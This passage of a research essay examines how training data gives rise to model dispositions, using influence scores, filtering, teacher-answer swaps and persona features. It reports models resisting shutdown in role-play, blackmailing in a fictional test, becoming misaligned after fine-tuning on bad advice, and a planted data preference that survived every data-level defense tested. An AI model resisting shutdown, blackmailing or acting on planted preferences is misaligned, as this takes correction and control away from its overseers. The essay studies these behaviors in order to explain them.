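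A random-removal curve shows how much of the data the model needs, but not whether it needs particular documents, since the first two cases both give 36 percent. To find out, the researcher has to compare it with a curve for targeted removal. If targeted removal reduces the disposition much more, the cause is at least partly concentrated. If the two curves match, the cause could be spread evenly, or the ranking could be poor.

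If training on one slice of the data produces the behavior, the rest of the data was unnecessary. Training on coding problems alone made OLMo 3 present both sides more often, so it did not need the examples about politics or ethics. This could be because the coding examples carry a faint trace of the habit, or because training on any assistant-like answers brings out a habit the model already had.

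**Testing the earlier model.** Rosser and Lee think many of the habits were already present before fine-tuning. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, OLMo 3 went through mid-training, which included a lot of mathematics, code and instructions. The model from that stage often failed to act as an assistant, which could have hidden its habits. When the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay," its behavior moved closer to the fine-tuned model's on most habits, though not on refusal.

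They also cut off the published model's answers just before a habit appeared and let the earlier model continue. For most habits, the earlier model continued much as the published model had. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, so fine-tuning probably taught both. Of these, only refusing was easy to filter out.

In a further check that started from the model before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. This suggests that mid-training was part of the reason filtering had failed earlier.

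Developers can locate a disposition's origin more directly by testing each training stage, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* takes a related approach, applying supervised fine-tuning to a Gemini model that had only been pretrained. It attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the combination of those two stages, not to later ones such as reinforcement learning.

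**Planting a known cause.** Removing exactly the 6,000 examples of risky financial advice eliminated the misalignment in Rosser and Lee's test, so the cause was known.

Filtering with the language model or the detector removed all or most of the planted behavior, so these two methods' failure on everyday habits is informative. The influence function's failure on those habits is much less informative, because it hardly beat random removal even on the planted behavior. Testing with a planted cause that any reader would recognize also can't show whether a method would find a subtle one.

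The coding-only model did not learn to refuse, so Rosser and Lee added back the 25 percent of documents that the detector or the language model had ranked highest for refusal, and refusals returned. Together with the successful filtering, this is good evidence that the ranking found causes of refusal. Adding the same number of random documents to another copy of the coding data would show how much the ranking contributed.

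### Changing the process that produced the data

Training on the same prompts with answers from another model can show whether the data teaches a disposition or only brings it out. If the behavior stays the same, it probably came from earlier training or from the prompts. If it changes, the answers matter, even if nobody can identify which ones. By this test, earlier training can't fully explain OLMo 3's sycophancy, because answers from different models moved it far above or below its starting rate.

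Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* applied the idea to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 of OLMo 3's prompts, with answers from different models. They then measured how often the fine-tuned model blackmailed someone in a fictional test, how often it doubted that the year was 2026, and how strongly it expressed negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong.

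The model still blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on OLMo 3's original answers, which came from two other models. The choice of teacher had little effect on negative emotion, so that trait must have depended on something else, such as the prompts in Gemini's own fine-tuning data.

The researchers then looked for smaller groups of prompts that mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using OLMo 3's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, while using Gemini's answers only for these prompts was enough to produce it. But deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, using 540 prompts that led to role-play.

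A researcher who tried only deletion would have concluded that these prompts were unimportant. They were enough to produce the behavior, but so were Gemini's answers to the remaining prompts. Replacing the answers worked better than deleting them because the new answers taught the model to behave differently, much as rewritten responses did in the study of abstention.

Google DeepMind concludes from this that most attribution methods are poorly suited to a behavior that any large enough subset of the data can produce. These methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, so they work better for behaviors that depend on a few examples. The same limitation could matter for security. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that a preference deliberately planted in training data survived every data-level defense tested.

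### Scoring kinds of documents

Influence scores may still help with a distributed cause if researchers compare kinds of documents instead of individual ones. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who scored about 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion documents in OLMo 3's training data. They combined the scores within each of 576 categories of topic and format. Literature was the category most closely tied to performance on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning.

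The researchers then made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, and its SocialIQA score fell further than when they removed random literary documents. This supports the ranking within literature, but it doesn't show that literature mattered more than other categories. To show that, they would have to remove equal amounts from several categories and compare the results, because adding up the documents' scores ignores interactions between them.

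Social reasoning is also a capability rather than a disposition, so the useful categories may be different for a trait such as sycophancy. Sorting Dolci's pairs by topic would have hidden the most important difference between the preferred and rejected answers, which was that different models wrote them.

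## Moving from attribution to explanation

Even a perfectly accurate ranking of training documents would be only part of an explanation. One of the most influential examples in the bad-advice dataset told a landscaper to learn interior design by watching television. Its rank doesn't show whether it mattered because the advice was wrong, because the tone was confident, or for some other reason. It also doesn't show what training on the example changed inside the model, or whether the same advice from a human careers forum would have had the same effect. Some researchers have tried to answer these questions by interpreting the highest-ranked texts, and others by changing one property of the texts and retraining the model.

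### From influential stories to imitation

Grosse and colleagues interpreted the texts. An early assistant had talked like a misaligned AI in three of their tests: it declined to be shut down, planned to defend a paperclip factory against anyone who tried to stop it, and declared that it wanted to become superintelligent. They concluded that this role-play came from imitation, not from sophisticated planning. Their argument has four steps:

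1. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences for the shutdown reply were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with a wish to survive. For the other two replies, they were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI.
2. No training sequence they found was nearly identical to a reply, so the model had not copied its words.
3. If the replies had come from planning, texts about complex plans should have ranked high, and none did.
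4. Imitation accounts for the rankings and is the simpler hypothesis, so there is no need to assume planning.

They call this weak evidence against planning and say they cannot rule it out. A model might have learned to plan from so many texts that no single one stands out. The table compares what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Expected top-ranked texts | Result for the 52-billion-parameter model |
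|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nearly identical sentences | None found |
| Imitation of themes | Similar characters and situations in different words | Found |
| Planning learned from texts about plans | Texts about complex plans | None found |
| Planning learned from a vast range of texts | Texts on the same subject as the reply, with none about planning standing out | Found |

The evidence against copying is good. One of the two searches selected texts that shared words with the exchange, so it would probably have found a near-copy if one existed.

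The evidence against planning is much weaker, because the second and fourth hypotheses predict almost the same ranking. The score measures how much each document made the exact words of the reply more likely. A model that had worked out a reason to resist shutdown would still have to express it in words about existing, learning and being switched off, and stories about reluctant computers would make those words more likely.

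The method may also miss how a model learns to plan. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions use a linear approximation, which cannot represent learning that requires several parts of a network to change together. If planning develops that way, the training documents that produced it would be missing from the ranking.

It is also unclear what counts as a text about planning. The article that ranked high for the superintelligence reply says a robot has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. A model trained on this passage could imitate the robot or learn the reasoning.

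Most of the support for imitation therefore comes from the fourth step. Suppose someone initially thinks imitation is ten times as likely as planning, and expects thematically similar texts to rank at the top with probability 0.9 under imitation and 0.6 under planning. Seeing such texts there multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 10:1 to 15:1. Nearly all of this person's confidence in imitation came before anyone computed a score. Strong initial odds were reasonable for 2023 models, but the same ranking would be much less convincing for a model known to plan well.

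Experiments could better distinguish imitation from planning. If a model resists shutdown because it is imitating stories, retraining it without stories and articles about self-preserving machines should make resistance much rarer. If it is planning, it should resist less when shutdown would help it reach its goal, even if the scene still reads like science fiction.

### What scores can rule out

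Influence functions can be useful even if this question remains unsettled. Grosse and colleagues point out that a single reply is consistent with anything from memorization to creative problem solving, and they argue that knowing which training sequences influenced it helps distinguish these possibilities. Their scores made copying an unlikely explanation. The scores also showed that an explanation based on shared phrases fits the 810-million-parameter model but not the larger one.

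In their most informative test, Grosse and colleagues edited the training text. If a model had learned a fact as a relation between two things, training text that stated the fact in either order should help it. But training sequences had a clear influence only when the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. For a query that asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, a sequence of English sentences each followed by its Mandarin translation scored 0.116. With each pair reversed, the score was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This counts against the model having learned a two-way relation, although they caution that a model could still learn one through processes that influence functions don't capture.

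Such tests take little computation, because they don't change the part of the formula that depends on the reply. A researcher who has scored the Hal scene could cut the mention of loneliness, compute one new gradient, and see how much the score falls. The result would still be a prediction about retraining, but it could show which edits are worth testing.

Researchers can also look for the property that mattered by splitting a document's score among its words, but the answer depends on how they split it. In the story of the man dying of thirst, one method gave high scores to "he" and "well", while another picked out "monster" and "anything to drink".

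Small edits are harder to score. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wanted to know which features of writing about animal welfare affect a model's views. They wrote pairs of passages that differed in one feature and scored each passage with MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the whole training run. As they added more pairs, the score differences shrank toward zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They think the two passages in a pair had nearly identical gradients, so the remaining difference was mostly noise. They stopped using scores and retrained models instead.

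### Wrong and overconfident advice

Paulo and colleagues tried to find out what the most influential examples of bad advice had in common. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the user's vulnerability. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate.

Paulo and colleagues then used the ratings to choose training data. Selecting data this way changed the rate of misalignment less than selecting it by influence score did, so the ratings had missed something that the scores captured. It could be a property outside the list or a combination of properties. They write that they have no convincing hypothesis about what it is.

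The correlation alone can't show that overconfidence matters. The retraining is an intervention, but it changes only which examples the model sees, not how confident they are. Overconfident examples may differ from the rest in many other ways, so selecting them also selects for those differences.

The paper prints the ten most and ten least influential pieces of career advice, which suggest a narrower idea, that absolute wording makes the advice influential. Six of the top ten answers and none of the bottom ten contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively". One of the six tells a future DevOps engineer to "focus solely on mastering HTML and CSS". Some of the bottom ten are close to reasonable, such as telling a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation and practice pitches with friends. Twenty examples are too few to establish a pattern, and absolute wording may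 be part of what the rating model counted as overconfidence. A researcher could test the idea by softening those words throughout the dataset while keeping the advice just as bad, then retraining.

### Changing one feature at a time

Brazilek and Dunn's main experiment was of this kind. They used 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten linguistic features. For example, in one passage sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped in a ventilation shaft, while in its counterpart preliminary data "suggests the possible presence" of one. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it, using five random seeds.

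They tested the models on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favored animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion, using mostly the same vocabulary. They measured the difference between the two answers' average log-probability per token. The table shows how much higher this difference was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it. Effects in parentheses were not statistically significant.

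| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | (+0.013) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | (+0.043) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | (+0.039) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

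Writing in the first person had no significant effect on either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position when the text asserts one, but learns only about the scene when the text describes a scene.

This is much better evidence about properties than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text themselves. But some pairs differ in more than style. The passage with moral vocabulary gives cruelty as the reason to free trapped animals, while its counterpart gives the risk of obstruction and contamination. In the pair for severe harm, one animal is bleeding and the other is resting comfortably.

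Writing style may also have affected the test results. Brazilek and Dunn note that the pro-welfare answers tend to use more declarative sentences and the other answers more concessive ones. Training on hedged text could therefore have made the other answers more likely without changing any view about animals.

Most of the positive effects on Llama were also smaller losses rather than gains. Before fine-tuning, both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's average preference fell from 0.774 to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words, and to 0.485 after training on passages without them. The emotion words therefore preserved an existing preference better than neutral words did. The models never wrote their own answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would defend animal welfare in conversation.

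### Persona features and the text that activates them

Vetter and colleagues looked first for the change inside the model and then for the text that produced it. They fine-tuned copies of four models on either bad advice or good advice from the same fields, then used sparse autoencoders to find features more active in the misaligned copies. From the features that shifted most, they chose 126 whose descriptions suggested traits such as deception or mockery, or safe behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed.

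Strengthening 25 of these features made aligned models give misaligned answers, while strengthening features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never did. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how well steering with that feature worked, so ranking features by correlation would have been a poor way to find the causes.

The researchers next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They then used some of these documents for fine-tuning. The evidence for each link in this chain is different:

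| Link | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature produces misaligned answers | Steering the feature changes the rate | Intervention on the model |
| The documents activate the feature | Average activation over each document | Correlation |
| Training on the documents strengthens the feature | The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases | Intervention on an already trained model |
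| The documents' content can produce misalignment | Question-and-answer pairs based on them worked better than pairs based on random documents | Intervention on fine-tuning data |
| The documents created the feature during pretraining | None | Untested |

The last link would explain where the disposition came from. The documents a model reacts to most strongly may not be the ones that created the disposition. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so nobody knows whether it included these documents. Testing the link would require adding or removing such documents during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

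There is better evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified the persona's direction before any model had become misaligned and then intervened on it, so the direction does not just describe damage that fine-tuning had already done. This is evidence about the mechanism, but it does not show which text created the persona.

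### Why some effects have no shares

The fine-tuning experiments raise the problem of how to divide an effect among several causes. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the selected documents, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs written from random documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content accounted for most of the misalignment, and the format and wording for the rest.

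When the selected documents were used in their original human wording, cleaned up and with a matching question added, the rate was only 4.6 percent, and nearly a third of the model's answers were incoherent. The synthetic form of the same content produced a rate of 10.4 percent, so the form adds 5.8 points. The selected content adds 6.4 points when the form is already synthetic. These effects add up to 12.2 points, more than the whole rate of 10.4, so they can't be shares of it. The content and the form seem to work mostly in combination.

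The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) illustrated the general problem in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking how much of a trait's variation across a population is associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. Even if all of a trait's variation is genetic today, a simple change of environment can still alter the trait, which is why some inherited metabolic disorders can be treated.

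The same thing can happen with training data. Suppose a set of stories raises resistance to shutdown by 20 percentage points in models without safety training and has no effect in models with it. The stories' average effect is then 2 points in a collection where 90 percent of models have had safety training and 18 points in one where 10 percent have, even though they affect each kind of model the same way in both collections.

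Lewontin wanted researchers to measure the norm of reaction, which is the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for training data would be a table showing how often the behavior occurs with and without certain documents, across different datasets and training methods. The experiments that changed which models wrote OLMo 3's preference data come closer to such a table than any ranking of documents by influence score.

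Lewontin's argument applies only partly to influence scores. An accurate score estimates the effect of an intervention, removing a document, while an analysis of variance describes existing differences. But both are local, because the influence function is also a linear approximation. Lewontin argued that an approximation holds only near the point where someone makes it, in reply to the defense that additive models are a good first approximation. He also rejected the appeal to Occam's razor, calling the preference for additive models "a pure a priori prejudice".

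He accepted that the shares are meaningful only when the causes really are additive. Otherwise, someone has to choose a background against which to measure them. *Diversity and its causes* restates his argument and gives three possible backgrounds: an even mix of genes and environments, a mix chosen by the researcher, or the mix that history produced. An influence score always uses the last of these, since its background is the dataset the developer happened to train on.

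### Document, property or process

A cause can be real but described at the wrong level of detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, who pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo held that the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused the peck, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. A cause should be proportional to its effect, described with neither too much detail nor too little.

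Other philosophers thought this too strict. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober considered a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It seems wrong to deny that setting X to 3 caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have done the same. James Woodward agrees in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim is false if it asserts a dependence that does not exist, but it is only incomplete if it leaves out dependences that do. "Sophie pecked because the target was colored" is false, since she would have ignored a blue one, while "because it was scarlet" is true but incomplete.

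Claims about single documents are usually incomplete. The landscaper example may well have made the model more misaligned, but thousands of other examples would have done the same, and a developer who knew only about that one would not know much about which data to avoid. Claims about properties of documents are more useful but easier to get wrong. For example, the claim "science fiction made the model resist shutdown" would be false if only stories with a sympathetic computer have that effect.

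The best description so far of what caused OLMo 3's sycophancy is the process that produced the preference data. Naming particular preference pairs would leave out that a random selection worked about as well. A description of the process can also be too specific. If a similar contrast between two other models would have had the same effect, then saying that Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers adds a detail that the explanation doesn't need.

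*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) adds that true causal claims can also differ in stability, which is how well a causal relationship holds up when background conditions change. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned every model that Paulo and colleagues tried, but the most influential examples differed from model to model. The claim that training on bad advice causes misalignment is therefore more stable than a claim about any one example, and a better guide to what would happen with a new model.

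Even "bad advice" may be too broad a description of the cause. Vetter and colleagues note that, as far as they know, every fine-tuning dataset shown to cause emergent misalignment was written by a language model. Fine-tuning on bad answers that people wrote to real questions would help show whether the claim should cover bad advice in general or only bad advice written by models. It would also help developers judge whether they need to worry about careless advice on human forums.
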